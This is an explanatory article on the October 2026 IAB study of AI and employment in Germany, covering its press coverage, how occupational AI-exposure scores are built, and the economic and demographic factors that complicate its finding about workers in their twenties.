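# The October 2026 IAB study of AI and employment in Germany

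## What the IAB reported and how it was received

On 13 October 2026 the Institute for Employment Research (IAB, from its German initials) in Nuremberg, the research arm of the Federal Employment Agency, published a study of artificial intelligence and jobs in Germany. IAB researchers tracked employment from 2022 to 2025, comparing occupations in which AI can do or speed up much of the work with those in which it can do less.

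Melanie Arntz, Michele Dinelli and Oliver Schlenker (2026) wrote up the results in *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger? Entwarnung mit Vorbehalt* ("AI as a job killer for career entrants? All-clear with reservations"), an article in the institute's online magazine, IAB-Forum. Arntz is the IAB's vice-director, and Dinelli and Schlenker are researchers there. The institute put out a press release the same morning through idw, a German news service for science announcements.

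According to that release, IAB's *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), full-time employment since 2022 had developed better in occupations more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. The exception was workers aged 20 to 29, whose full-time employment fell by 1.2 percentage points more in the more exposed occupations. In this age group, the association between AI exposure and employment was slightly negative and not statistically significant, but it grew stronger over time. The researchers thought the weak economy was the main reason young people's employment had fallen. They saw a possible warning sign of AI's effects in manufacturing and in occupations that do not typically require a degree.

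### Percentage points, association and significance

*KI und Berufseinstieg* (2026), an article in the IT management magazine manage it, reports that full-time employment among people in their twenties fell by 3.8 percent in the more exposed occupations and by 2.6 percent in the less exposed ones, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. If each group had started with 1,000 full-time workers, 962 would remain in the more exposed occupations and 974 in the less exposed ones. The gap sounds much bigger as a ratio, because 3.8 is nearly 50 percent more than 2.6.

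An association means that two quantities move together, which alone does not show that one causes the other. Rain increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams, but umbrellas do not cause the jams. In the German case, the economy is the obvious candidate for a common cause.

A result is statistically significant when it is larger than chance would be likely to produce if there were no true relationship. Getting 600 heads in 1,000 coin tosses is a reason to suspect the coin, while six in ten is not. Researchers often express the same idea as a range around their estimate, usually a 95 percent range. In a note to its chart of firms' AI use, *Entwicklung des betrieblichen Einsatzes von KI* (2026), the IAB explains that if it had run its survey 100 times in the same way, about 95 of the resulting ranges would contain the true value.

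When such a range includes zero, the data are compatible with no relationship. But a range centred on the estimate that includes zero must extend to at least twice the estimate, so the data are also compatible with a stronger link between AI and young people's jobs than the one estimated. A result that is "not significant" therefore does not prove that AI made no difference.

### The institute and what it counts

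The Federal Employment Agency runs Germany's public job placement service and pays unemployment insurance benefits. It also holds the employment records that firms submit for social security, which give its research institute, the IAB, unusually complete data on who works in which occupation. Politicians and official advisers regularly consult the IAB. *Selected results of advisory services by the Institute for Employment Research* include a statement on the minimum wage for a Bundestag committee in January 2026 and evidence for the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the federal government.

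In its research plan for 2026, the IAB (2025) named firms' use of generative AI and its effects on employment as a focus. The October study's three authors were also among the 26 people who wrote the institute's statement for a Council hearing on 8 September 2026. That statement covered the labour market in general and the consequences of AI, and it appears in the IAB's *All publications on the topic "Arbeitsmarkt und künstliche Intelligenz"*.

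German employers must register their employees with the social insurance system and report each person's occupation and whether the job is full-time or part-time. The agency uses these reports to calculate its standard measure, the number of employees subject to social security contributions. That number covers most people who work for a wage, including part-timers and apprentices. It leaves out the self-employed and tenured civil servants. It also leaves out people whose only work is a mini-job, a form of low-paid employment with a monthly earnings cap and reduced contributions, whom the agency counts separately.

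Full-time employment, the measure in the IAB's release, is narrower because it excludes part-time work, mini-jobs and self-employment. The institute did not define the term or say whether apprentices count in the release. This matters because many German apprentices are in their early twenties, so a change in the number of training places could shift the figure for the youngest group.

The choice of measure also limits what the study could detect. The figures exclude freelancers, so they miss a translator who loses commissions to a machine. An employee who moves from full-time to part-time drops out of the figures despite still having a job. The figures also count people in work rather than hires and dismissals, so a fall could mean that firms dismissed staff, hired fewer newcomers, or had fewer people of that age to hire.

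### The economy from 2022 to 2026

The study covers a weak period for the German economy. The IAB (2025) estimated that output fell by 0.2 percent in 2024 and expected it to grow by 0.2 percent in 2025. It forecast that employment would grow by only 0.1 percent in each of 2025 and 2026. Gartner, Hellwagner and colleagues (2025), in *Fiskalpolitik stützt Konjunktur und Arbeitsmarkt*, attributed a setback in the second quarter of 2025 mainly to foreign trade, with exports slipping by 0.1 percent after growing by 2.5 percent in the first quarter.

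Unemployment rose over the same period. INSM's *IAB: Demografie bremst Wirtschaft aus* (2025), a business-funded campaign group's summary of the institute's forecast, puts the expected rise at 159,000 in 2025, to about 2.95 million. In its forecast the following spring, the IAB (2026) said that the weak economy and a "transformation crisis", its term for the upheaval of structural change, had impaired the labour market since 2022. It expected unemployment to rise by another 40,000 in 2026 and output to grow by 0.8 percent, helped by government spending. The autumn forecast had put growth at 1.1 percent.

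Total employment hardly changed during this time. *Ausländische Beschäftigte stabilisieren den deutschen Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), an article on the trade site experten.de, reports 34.84 million employees subject to social security contributions in April 2026, a seasonally adjusted drop of 5,000. It attributes the near stability to foreign workers, whose number had reached a record 5.97 million.

Germany's ageing population also affects employment, independently of AI and the business cycle. The IAB expected the potential labour force, meaning people in work plus those who could take up work, to shrink in 2026 for the first time, by 40,000. Once it shrinks, total employment can fall even if firms want to hire and machines have replaced no one. This is one reason to compare occupations with each other, as the IAB did, rather than track national employment.

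### One release, opposite headlines

The study appeared during an existing debate about AI and jobs. In March 2026 the IAB researcher Enzo Weber wrote a guest article on youth unemployment for the weekly *Die Zeit*, titled "AI is no job killer!". That summer, members of the Bundestag asked the federal government in writing whether AI could make it harder in the long term to enter the labour market, and whether firms had changed how they hire and train because of it. They also cited a study of 12 June by the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, and asked about pressure on graduates' starting salaries.

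The IAB published its release online at 9:56. Forty minutes later, a report by the news agency dpa was on the site of a regional paper, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Studie: KI lässt Beschäftigung noch nicht schrumpfen* (2026), or "Study: AI is not yet making employment shrink". By early afternoon, the news channel ntv had published *Studie liefert Hinweise auf erschwerten Berufseinstieg durch KI* (2026), whose headline instead emphasizes evidence that AI is making it harder to start a career. It ran under the tag "Warning sign for younger people". The headline of *Berufseinstieg erschwert: KI trifft junge Menschen in Deutschland* (2026), from ntv's sister broadcaster RTL, is that AI is hitting young people in Germany, with no mention of a study or evidence.

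The dpa headline describes workers of all ages together, while ntv and RTL singled out those in their twenties. Both headlines could be supported from the same page. In the teaser under its headline, dpa wrote that many people fear for their jobs and that labour market data do not currently support this fear. ntv and RTL ran almost the same two sentences but added that this was true at least for most age groups.

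The headlines about young people go further than the IAB did. They present AI as a cause, with wording such as AI "hits" young people or careers are harder to start "because of" AI. In its release, the IAB reported an association that was not statistically significant, and Schlenker described the influence of AI as probably minor compared with that of the economy. The headlines also refer to career entry, but the figures group people by age, and a 29-year-old who finished an apprenticeship at 19 has been working for ten years.

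Dpa's version also has problems, though its calm headline makes them easier to miss. The report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung gives the 1.2 points for the under-30s and calls the relationship negative, but does not mention that it was not significant. It also omits the weak economy, which the IAB considered the main explanation. The IAB had written of a "possible" warning sign in manufacturing and in non-academic occupations, but dpa reported that the institute's researchers saw dangers from AI in industry. Readers of the full article could come away more worried about young workers than the release warranted.

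Other outlets differed in similar ways. The headline of pressetext's *KI ist in Deutschland bislang kein Jobkiller* gave only the reassuring half of the finding, that AI has so far been no job killer in Germany. The financial newswire Dow Jones added that people starting their careers are affected, in *IAB: KI bisher kein Jobkiller - aber Berufseinsteiger betroffen* (2026). That headline nearly matches the institute's own wording but omits "increasingly". A month later, the outlet manage concluded that the data gave employers no grounds for blanket job cuts, but that they should protect the routes by which young people enter a trade.

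Some of the confusion began at the IAB. Its press release put both findings in the title, "AI so far no job killer, but career entrants increasingly affected". The German word for "affected" is *betroffen*, and the institute's technical term for AI exposure is *KI-Betroffenheit*. Exposure covers occupations where AI helps as well as those where it might replace people, but readers who see *betroffen* in a headline about job killers are likely to take it to mean harmed. The two-sentence summary accompanying Arntz and colleagues' study on the IAB-Forum site also refers to a small but increasingly negative "effect" among younger workers, while the press release uses the more careful "association". An editor relying on that summary could reasonably have written that AI was making careers harder to start.

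## How an occupation is counted as exposed to AI

The IAB compared occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, so its result depends on how it sorted them. Researchers calculate exposure because they can't observe it directly. They usually split an occupation into tasks and judge what AI can do with each one. This takes several decisions, so two careful teams can produce different lists of exposed occupations.

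### Building a score from tasks

Most scores start from a list of what people in an occupation do. American researchers usually take theirs from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. The German counterpart is BERUFENET, which the Federal Employment Agency runs. Raters then give each task a number. They may be experts, paid survey participants or an AI model. A typical scale runs from 1, if AI could do the task or greatly speed it up, through 0.5, if it could help to a limited extent, to 0, if it could not help. Finally, the researchers average the ratings, giving more weight to tasks that take more time or matter more:

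E = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

E is the occupation's exposure score, r is the rating of each task and w is that task's weight. The example here is a bookkeeper with a 40-hour week, and all its numbers are invented.

| Task | Hours per week (w) | Rating (r) | w × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording invoices and payments | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Checking accounts against bank statements | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
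| Preparing monthly reports | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Settling disputed bills with customers and suppliers | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | | 24 |

The bookkeeper's score is 24 divided by 40, or 0.6. For the same work, a researcher who did not know the hours would have to weight the four tasks equally and would get 0.5. One who counted only the tasks a machine could do entirely by itself might accept just the first, which gives 0.25.

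An exposure score is mainly useful for ranking occupations. A score of 0.6 for bookkeeping does not mean that 60 percent of bookkeepers will lose their jobs, or that AI will save 60 percent of their time. Researchers often choose a cutoff in the ranking to form two groups. If bookkeeping ranks 30th out of 100, it belongs to the more exposed group when the cutoff is in the middle, but to the less exposed group when only the top 20 count as exposed. Researchers can also skip the cutoff and estimate how employment changes as the score rises. This keeps the difference between slightly and very exposed occupations, but the simplest version assumes that equal increases in the score go with equal changes in employment.

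### What AI could do and what people use it for

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans created one of the best-known scores before ChatGPT was released, and based it on abilities instead of tasks. They linked ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, to 52 human abilities, such as understanding speech, and scored each occupation by how much it relies on those abilities.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues designed their score for language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and published it in *Science* in 2024. They asked whether such a model could make each task much faster without lowering quality. The threshold is a time saving of 50 percent, according to Klaeui and Siegenthaler's study of the Swiss labour market, *KI und der Schweizer Arbeitsmarkt* (2025). The British index in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) has a lower threshold, a saving of 25 percent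 beyond what existing productivity tools offer. If AI cut an hour's work to 40 minutes, the task would count as exposed in the British index but not in Eloundou's. With the lower threshold, nearly all British jobs had some exposure by 2023/24, but only a minority had a lot.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, also rates tasks. Its 2025 index considers both the average rating in an occupation and how much the ratings vary. The invented bookkeeper's tasks average 0.6, but she spends eight hours a week on disputes that AI cannot settle. The average alone would not distinguish her from someone whose tasks all score 0.6. The ILO expects most of the affected occupations to change rather than disappear, according to *manage it*.

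Exposure to AI can also be measured from sources other than ratings, such as patents and records of how people use AI. *AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation* (Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler, 2024) uses patents to measure exposure to AI and to robots. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with its AI model, Claude, to the tasks in O*NET. *AI's real labor impact* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site IO+, covers a newer Anthropic measure, "observed exposure", from March 2026.

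Records of use have an advantage over ratings because they cover what people have actually done with AI. But they come from one company's product, and the person asking about bookkeeping may be a bookkeeper, a shop owner or a student. The difference matters a great deal if the shop owner used to pay a bookkeeper for the answer.

Since 2013, the IAB has had its own measure, the "substitutability potential" (*Substituierbarkeitspotenzial*). This is the share of an occupation's core tasks that computers or computer-controlled machines could already do fully automatically. According to Katharina Grienberger, Britta Matthes and Wiebke Paulus of the IAB (2024), three coders independently research whether a suitable machine or program exists for each of more than 9,000 tasks. Occupational experts use training regulations and job advertisements to decide which tasks are core ones. Because the researchers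 do not know how long each task takes, they weight all core tasks equally.

This test is stricter than Eloundou's because a program that only helps with a task does not count. It is also broader because it covers every kind of computer-controlled machine. A welding robot, for example, can raise an occupation's substitutability potential even if a language model would be useless for that work.

### What is known about the October study's measure

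The IAB did not say in its press release which measure of exposure it used for its October results, or what cutoff it used to separate more exposed occupations from less exposed ones. It needed a cutoff to compare the two groups, but it could have calculated the association it reported for people in their twenties without one.

In another IAB publication from 2026, *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI*, Friedrich and Kagerl studied which German firms use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or program code. One characteristic they examined was "occupational *KI-Betroffenheit*", which they calculated from Eloundou's data. But the October study has different authors, who may have chosen another measure.

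The release does contain one clue. The IAB wrote that occupations not typically requiring a degree are less exposed on average than graduate occupations. The substitutability potential for 2022 gives the opposite order:

| Requirement level | Typical qualification | Share of tasks a machine could do |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | No vocational training | 57 percent |
| Skilled worker | At least two years of vocational training | 62 percent |
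| Specialist | Master craftsman, technician or bachelor's degree | 50 percent |
| Expert | At least four years of university | 36 percent |

So the October ranking probably did not come from those scores. Newer scores could give a different ranking, since the IAB recalculates the potential every three years and expert occupations had the largest increase between 2019 and 2022, at almost ten percentage points. Still, the order in the release fits the general pattern for AI exposure. Hall and Santiago-Vela (2025), in *Arbeiten mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, list several studies, including work by Felten and by Gathmann, in which graduates have the highest exposure. The ranking could therefore be based on any of several measures.

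The missing line matters because the difference of 1.2 percentage points between young workers in the two groups depends on how occupations are divided. If the more exposed group were only the top fifth, the difference could be larger or smaller. The ifo Institute's indicator, in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), also concerns occupations with high exposure, but these may not be the same occupations.

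### From American tasks to German job codes

Scores based on O*NET cover American occupations. German employment records use a different system, the *Klassifikation der Berufe 2010* (KldB, "classification of occupations"). It has five levels and sorts roughly 18,900 job titles, according to *How Exposed Is the German Job Market to AI?*, an online analysis of German occupational data. The first four digits of a code narrow down the field of work, and the fifth gives the requirement level, from helper to expert.

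Researchers who apply American exposure scores in Germany must first match them to German occupation codes. They commonly convert the American codes to the International Standard Classification of Occupations and then to the German codes. Many occupations have no exact match at either step. Suppose a German code corresponds to two American occupations, with scores of 0.8 and 0.3. A simple average gives 0.55. If nine in ten of the German workers do the first job, a weighted average of 0.75 is better. With a threshold of 0.6, the occupation would count as exposed under the weighted average but not under the simple one.

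Even when German and American job titles match exactly, the work may differ. Germany trains many office workers as *Industriekaufleute*, industrial clerks whose apprenticeship covers purchasing, sales, accounting and personnel. The exposure score for an American accounts clerk would describe only part of that job.

A 2020 revision of the German occupational classification moved some skilled occupations into the helper category. When the IAB compared 2019 with 2022, the substitutability potential of helper occupations appeared to fall by about two points. Further analysis showed that the potential had stayed roughly the same and that the revision had caused the apparent fall. That apparent fall is larger than the gap between young workers in the October study, although the two figures measure different things.

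An average for a broad occupational group can also hide large differences within it. The IBE (2025), an employment research institute in Ludwigshafen, looked up IT occupations in the Job-Futuromat, the website where the IAB publishes the substitutability potential of individual occupations. The figures ranged from 36 percent for IT managers to 86 percent for IT system electronics technicians.

If such sorting errors are random, they make the two groups look more alike. For example, if employment growth in two groups of equal size really differs by 10 points, but one in ten workers in each group belongs in the other, the measured difference is only 8 points. This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting a small, statistically insignificant association like the one the IAB found for young workers. But the errors may not be random. A translation that put too many factory jobs in the more exposed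 group during an industrial slump would make AI look more harmful than it was.

### Exposure and replacement

Economists call it automation when AI does a task in place of a worker, and augmentation when AI helps the worker do the task better or faster. A rating based on time saved covers both. If a bookkeeper can record invoices in half the time, her employer may give her other work, take on more clients or employ fewer bookkeepers, and the rating is the same in each case. In the press release, Arntz said that higher exposure does not necessarily mean weaker employment.

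Hall and Santiago-Vela warn of an "exposure fallacy", the mistake of inferring from a high exposure score that jobs will disappear. They repeat an exchange in which the reply was that automation both replaces experts and augments expertise.

Few occupations look more exposed to AI than software development. Developers' substitutability potential rose by about 30 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, as generative AI became able to write code. Yet the IAB's researchers found no occupation in which code generators could do all the typical tasks. Programming is only part of a developer's job, and someone still has to specify what the software should do and notice when the AI's code doesn't do it. AI has become much better at programming since 2022, so the share of tasks it can do is surely higher now.

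Employment could fall or rise even in an occupation with a very high share. Suppose AI halves the time needed to build software. A company with 100 developers then needs only 50 to produce as much as before. If software becomes cheaper and customers order 50% more, it needs 75. If they order twice as much, it needs all 100, and if they order more than that, it has to hire. The exposure score does not measure customer demand, so it cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

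The score also applies to the whole occupation, so a 23-year-old developer who mostly fixes small bugs has the same score as a 50-year-old developer who designs systems and negotiates with clients. Any difference between age groups in the October results must therefore come from something other than the scores of their occupations, such as different tasks within them or different treatment by employers.

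Employers may also not use AI at all. Friedrich and Kagerl report that when the IAB surveyed German firms between July and November 2025, 24 percent used generative AI, 9 percent planned to, and 67 percent did neither. The firms that use it tend to be large and employ nearly 40 percent of workers, though not all of those workers use AI themselves. According to an article in the F.A.Z. (2026), a German daily, less than 40 percent of AI's technical potential is used even in fields well suited to it, such as programming.

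Friedrich and Kagerl found that firms with more staff in exposed occupations were significantly more likely to use generative AI, even after allowing for size, industry and other characteristics. This is mild evidence that exposure scores help identify where generative AI is used, but it doesn't show whether firms are using it to automate work or to augment it.

### When rankings disagree and scores age

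Large groups can switch places in the exposure ranking when the measure changes, as graduates and skilled workers do. Production occupations have the highest substitutability potential of any field, but many of their tasks involve handling materials and machines, which a language model cannot do.

A reversal like this could change an employment result. If exposure were measured by substitutability potential, the more exposed group would include many factory workers, and a slump in manufacturing would reduce its employment regardless of AI's effect. If it were measured by a score for language models, the group would include more office workers and graduates, whose employers may have had a better few years. The IAB did not say in its release whether its findings hold under a different measure. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* reports that the British index had more predictive power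 than existing exposure measures, so the measures are evidently not interchangeable.

Scores also go out of date, some much faster than others. Of the 4,316 occupations that the IAB listed in both 2019 and 2022, 2,234 had the same substitutability potential in both years. Over the same period, the figure rose from 20 to 40 percent for journalists and writers and from 50 to 88 percent for fashion designers. When the IAB published these scores in 2024, it commented that generative AI could not yet argue systematically or recognise connections, a judgement that no longer holds.

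An old exposure score can understate AI's effect on jobs if AI has improved more at some tasks than at others. The score leaves occupations whose work AI has only recently become able to do in the less exposed group. If those occupations then lose jobs, the less exposed group does worse and the gap between the groups narrows, so AI appears to have had a smaller effect than it did. If AI had improved equally at everything, old scores would be too low but would still rank occupations correctly, and the groups could still be compared.

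The newest score can understate an occupation's exposure, because AI may already have changed the occupation's tasks. Suppose firms let AI record their invoices, and the remaining bookkeepers spend their days settling disputes. A new task list would consist mostly of settling disputes, and bookkeeping would look barely exposed even though AI had taken over the rest of the work. Friedrich and Kagerl avoided a similar problem in their study by using firms' characteristics from mid-2022, before ChatGPT appeared. For occupations, researchers can keep the old task list and update only the ratings of what AI can do.

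## Employment in more and less exposed occupations since 2022

Between 2022 and 2025, full-time employment developed better in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones. The IAB also published the gap for three age groups:

| Age | Employment growth in more exposed occupations, compared with less exposed ones | If each group began with 100,000 full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | 1.2 points lower | 1,200 fewer workers |
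| 30 to 39 | Almost 6 points higher | Almost 6,000 more |
| 40 to 64 | About 5 points higher | About 5,000 more |

Among the youngest workers, employment fell by 3.8 percent in the more exposed group and 2.6 percent in the less exposed group, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. The two percentages were reported in the magazine *manage it* and do not appear in the IAB's release. The less exposed group's fall was about two thirds as large as the more exposed group's, so the comparison links only the remaining third of the larger fall to AI exposure.

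For older workers, the release gives the gaps in growth but not the growth rates themselves. A six-point gap could mean that employment grew by 7 percent in more exposed occupations and 1 percent in less exposed ones, or that it grew by only 1 percent in the more exposed occupations and fell by 5 percent in the others.

The total for all ages is a poor measure of how young workers fared, because they are a minority. If 20 percent of full-time workers in both groups were in their twenties, 25 percent in their thirties and 55 percent older, the three gaps would average out to about 4 points in favour of the more exposed occupations. If the more exposed occupations trailed by 10 points among the youngest workers instead of 1.2, they would still be ahead by about 2 points overall.

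*Berufseinstieg vor dem Hintergrund von künstlicher Intelligenz und konjunktureller Schwäche* (2026), the federal government's answer to questions from the Greens in January, describes an earlier IAB analysis that repeated a well-known US analysis with German data. The IAB analysis found no pronounced fall in employment since the arrival of ChatGPT, either among younger workers or in more exposed occupations. The ifo Institute's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) also describes employment as stable overall.

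### What the comparison assumes

The IAB concludes, as part of its headline finding, that AI is not cutting jobs in general, because the more exposed occupations did better than the less exposed ones. This reasoning assumes that a general cut would be largest in occupations where AI can do most of the work.

The weak point is the "should". More exposed occupations would do worse only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in roughly the same way, and nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. The gap that the IAB measured has three parts:

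observed gap = gap without AI + AI's effect on more exposed occupations − AI's effect on less exposed occupations

Very different combinations can produce the same result. In this table of invented numbers, all in percentage points, each row gives the gap of 6 points that the IAB roughly found for workers in their thirties:

| What happened | Gap without AI | AI's effect on more exposed | AI's effect on less exposed | Observed gap |
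|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI made no difference | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| AI slowed growth | 9 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| AI cost jobs everywhere | 6 | −3 | −3 | 6 |
| AI created jobs | 2 | +4 | 0 | 6 |

The "AI slowed growth" row describes something few people would call a job cut. For example, a company might plan to expand its accounts department from 100 people to 109 but stop at 106 because AI took over some of the work. Nobody loses a job, but the company hires three fewer people. The IAB's finding is compatible with many such cases. It is much harder to reconcile with AI having destroyed exposed jobs on a large scale, because exposed occupations would then have had to outgrow less exposed ones by an enormous margin without AI.

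Comparing occupations cannot detect the case in the "AI cost jobs everywhere" row. An insurer that needs fewer clerks may also need fewer cleaners and canteen staff, whose work AI cannot do. If both groups lose equally, the gap between them does not change. Workers who switch occupations distort the comparison in the other direction. A clerk who becomes a bus driver counts as one job fewer in the more exposed group and one more in the less exposed group, so a single move counts twice in the gap.

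Companies do not expect AI to affect only office jobs. In the ifo Institute's *A Quarter of Companies in Germany Expect Job Cuts* (2025), 27.1 percent of all firms and more than a third of those in industry expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years. Only 5.2 percent expected additional jobs. Firms that expected cuts estimated them at around 8 percent on average. If those firms were of average size, that would be about 2 percent of all jobs over five years, or 0.4 percent a year. A loss that small, spread over many occupations, could easily go unnoticed among other changes in the labour market. A much larger loss would probably have shown up in total employment, which has hardly changed.

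### Growth before 2022

The best way to check the "gap without AI" is to calculate the same gap for a period before ChatGPT. If more exposed occupations were already growing 6 points faster than less exposed ones over three years, the gap did not change when generative AI arrived. If they were growing 9 points faster, their relative growth slowed, and AI is a possible cause. If they were growing only 2 points faster, their relative growth sped up. The IAB's release contains no figures from before 2022, so readers cannot tell from it which of these happened.

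Other evidence suggests that the more exposed occupations were already growing faster before 2022. Graduate occupations are more exposed on average, and employers' demand for highly qualified staff has grown over the past decade. The German government compared the vacancies that employers registered with the Federal Employment Agency in 2015 and 2025. The number was about the same for skilled workers with vocational training, but about 46 percent higher in 2025 for specialists and experts. The comparison does not show when the increase happened, but at least some of it probably came before 2022.

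Technologies other than AI also affect less exposed occupations. In the presentation *Auswirkungen von KI auf den Arbeitsmarkt*, IAB researcher Stops (2025) distinguished AI from ordinary rule-based software. AI is aimed more at highly skilled tasks, while ordinary software is aimed more at simpler ones. A warehouse that installs ordinary software to plan its shelves may need fewer workers, and those job losses would count in the less exposed group. They would make the more exposed occupations look better by comparison, for a reason unrelated to AI's effect on them.

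Starting the comparison in 2022 can make later employment look worse, especially in occupations that depend heavily on the business cycle. That year is a natural baseline because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of it, but it was also a good year for the German labour market. Unemployment reached a low of 2.4 million in 2022 before rising to 2.8 million in 2024, according to the IAB's *Zentrale Befunde zu aktuellen Arbeitsmarktthemen 2025* (2025). A longer series would show whether young workers' employment in 2022 was normal or unusually high.

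### How ageing moves workers between groups

The people in each of the IAB's age groups change over time. Someone who was 28 in 2022 was 31 in 2025 and had moved from the youngest group to the next, even if they stayed in the same job.

The employment figure for people in their twenties is more sensitive to hiring than it looks, because people leave the group when they turn 30. Suppose that 100,000 full-time workers are spread evenly over the ages from 20 to 29. About 10,000 turn 30 each year, so 30,000 leave the group over three years. If 27,400 newcomers replace them, the group shrinks by 2.6 percent, as it did in the less exposed occupations. If 26,200 do, it shrinks by 3.8 percent. A gap of 1.2 points in employment therefore corresponds to about 4 percent fewer newcomers. The difference in newcomers is more relevant to a school leaver, but it is still modest and only as reliable as the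 employment gap, which may be due to chance.

Employment among workers in their thirties can also grow because more workers turn 30 than turn 40. Suppose that firms hired many graduates in the years before 2022 in an occupation such as software development, which then had 100,000 workers in their thirties. If 11,000 younger workers turn 30 each year and 9,000 workers turn 40, the group grows by 6 percent in three years without any hiring. The IAB reported an advantage of about that size, so its result for this age group could partly reflect hiring decisions from before generative AI existed.

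The institute did not say in its release whether it had corrected for this. The German government gave a similar warning about its own employment figures for younger workers. It said that anyone interpreting the figures has to allow for demographic effects, but that the statistics do not show how large these effects are.

The IAB also found an advantage for more exposed occupations across all ages combined. This result is more robust than the figure for any single age group because workers moving from one age group to the next don't change the total, though young people starting work and older people retiring still do.

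### Why more exposed occupations did better

Germany's industrial slump is the most obvious explanation, since a typical measure of AI exposure puts many factory jobs in the less exposed group. Economists at the bank ING reported that industrial employment was still 2.5 percent below its pre-pandemic level at the end of 2024, while total employment in February 2025 was 1.3 percent above its own pre-pandemic level.

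But a decline of that size is too small to produce a gap of 5 or 6 percentage points on its own. If half of all workers in less exposed occupations were in industry and none of those in more exposed occupations were, a 2.5 percent fall in industrial employment would create a gap of 1.25 points, and a fall twice as large would create one of 2.5. ING also found that recent job growth came mainly from the public sector. This could favour either group, because administrators are likely to be highly exposed to AI, and nursery teachers and nurses much less so.

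Demand for skilled office work could explain more of the gap. The rise in vacancies for specialists and experts since 2015 fits this explanation, but the most recent figures do not. IWH's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a short analysis from an economic research institute in Halle, reports that registered vacancies fell more in knowledge, technical and creative occupations, where the institute considers AI most relevant, than in others. The number of people looking for work in software development has also risen since 2023, especially among the more highly qualified. IWH could not tell whether AI, the weak economy or some other structural change was responsible.

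Vacancies fell most in the kinds of occupation where employment held up best. This can happen when firms keep their staff but stop recruiting. Vacancies then drop at once, while employment, which includes everyone hired earlier, falls slowly, starting with the youngest workers. The IAB's age pattern looks much like this, but it doesn't show whether firms stopped recruiting because of AI or because of weak demand.

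A third possibility is that AI itself helped, by making exposed workers more productive and therefore more worth employing. IWH cites research in which people in exposed occupations tend to gain when AI complements their work well and risk being replaced when it does not. Oliver Schlenker, who co-wrote the October study, also expects the effect to differ by age. Interviewed in Lohner's *Wie stark KI Berufseinsteiger unter Druck setzt* (2026), he discussed how generative AI can become a competitor for young workers in particular and how older workers benefit.

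The timing makes it unlikely that augmentation explains most of the gap. Friedrich and Kagerl found that only 5 percent of German establishments used generative AI in 2023, and the 24 percent that used it in 2025 employ nearly 40 percent of workers. To raise employment in exposed occupations by 6 points overall, AI would have had to raise it by about 15 points in the establishments that use it, or somewhat less if exposed workers are concentrated there. Most of those establishments had adopted it within the previous two years, which is little time for so large an effect. By the same arithmetic, the gap of 1.2 points for young workers would require a loss of only 3 points in those establishments.

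These adoption figures are a lower limit because employees can use AI without telling their employer. The IAB (2026) cites an estimate that 31 percent of employees in Germany used AI at work in 2025. Unreported use may save employees time, but managers who do not know about it are unlikely to change the number of jobs because of it.

Finally, German firms tend to protect the staff they already have. The German government notes that many adjust to turbulent times by changing how much they hire. In 2024, firms also kept a record 79 percent of those who completed an apprenticeship. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2026), the research foundation of the German trade unions, describes cases in which firms do not seem to have introduced AI to save on staff. It sees this as a sign of the positive influence of co-determination, employees' legal right to a say in company decisions. The foundation has an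 interest in that conclusion and calls the findings a snapshot.

Protection of existing staff is a good explanation for why older workers did better than younger ones in the same occupations, but not for why 45-year-olds in more exposed occupations did better than those in less exposed ones, since both groups are protected. The slump in industry and the longer shift towards highly qualified work are the best-supported explanations for that difference.

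### Hours, pay, freelancers and vacancies

AI could also change working life without changing the number of full-time jobs, most simply by changing how many hours people work. If a company with 100 full-time employees cancels two hours of weekly overtime for each of them, it cuts 200 hours of work a week, the equivalent of five 40-hour jobs, but all 100 still count as full-time workers.

Pay could also fall. The OECD's *German Companies Anticipate AI-Driven Wage Declines* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents and hazards, summarises ifo Institute surveys of German firms that use AI. More of these firms expected AI to harm wages and job entry than to improve them, and they were most pessimistic about workers with less than five years of experience. If the firms are right, young people could be worse off even if they keep their jobs.

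These are expectations, and data from the United States suggest otherwise. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a 2025 study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that firms there adjusted mainly through the number of jobs and much less through pay. Quick pay cuts are even harder in Germany, where collective agreements set many wages. Pay is worth tracking, but there is little sign yet of a large AI effect on pay that employment figures miss.

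Freelancers are a more serious omission, because their absence could make employees look safer than their occupation is. Suppose a publisher employs ten full-time translators and buys the same amount of work from freelancers. If AI halves the work needed, the publisher can cancel all the freelance contracts and keep its ten employees, so full-time employment does not change. But if AI then reduces the work further, the publisher will have no freelancers left to cut.

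Vacancies react faster than employment. *Developer jobs under AI pressure*, a heise online interview about data from the job site Indeed, reports that the number of advertised software jobs in Germany is about 37 percent lower than in 2020. For junior positions, the fall is 54 percent.

Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring. In the example of 100,000 workers in their twenties, a 54 percent fall in the number of newcomers, sustained for three years, would shrink the group by about 16 percent. The actual fall across all the more exposed occupations was 3.8 percent. Software development may have done much worse than the other exposed occupations, but firms may also advertise less because they already receive plenty of applications or fill several posts through one advertisement. The official figures are also incomplete, since employers register only about half of all vacancies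 with the Federal Employment Agency.

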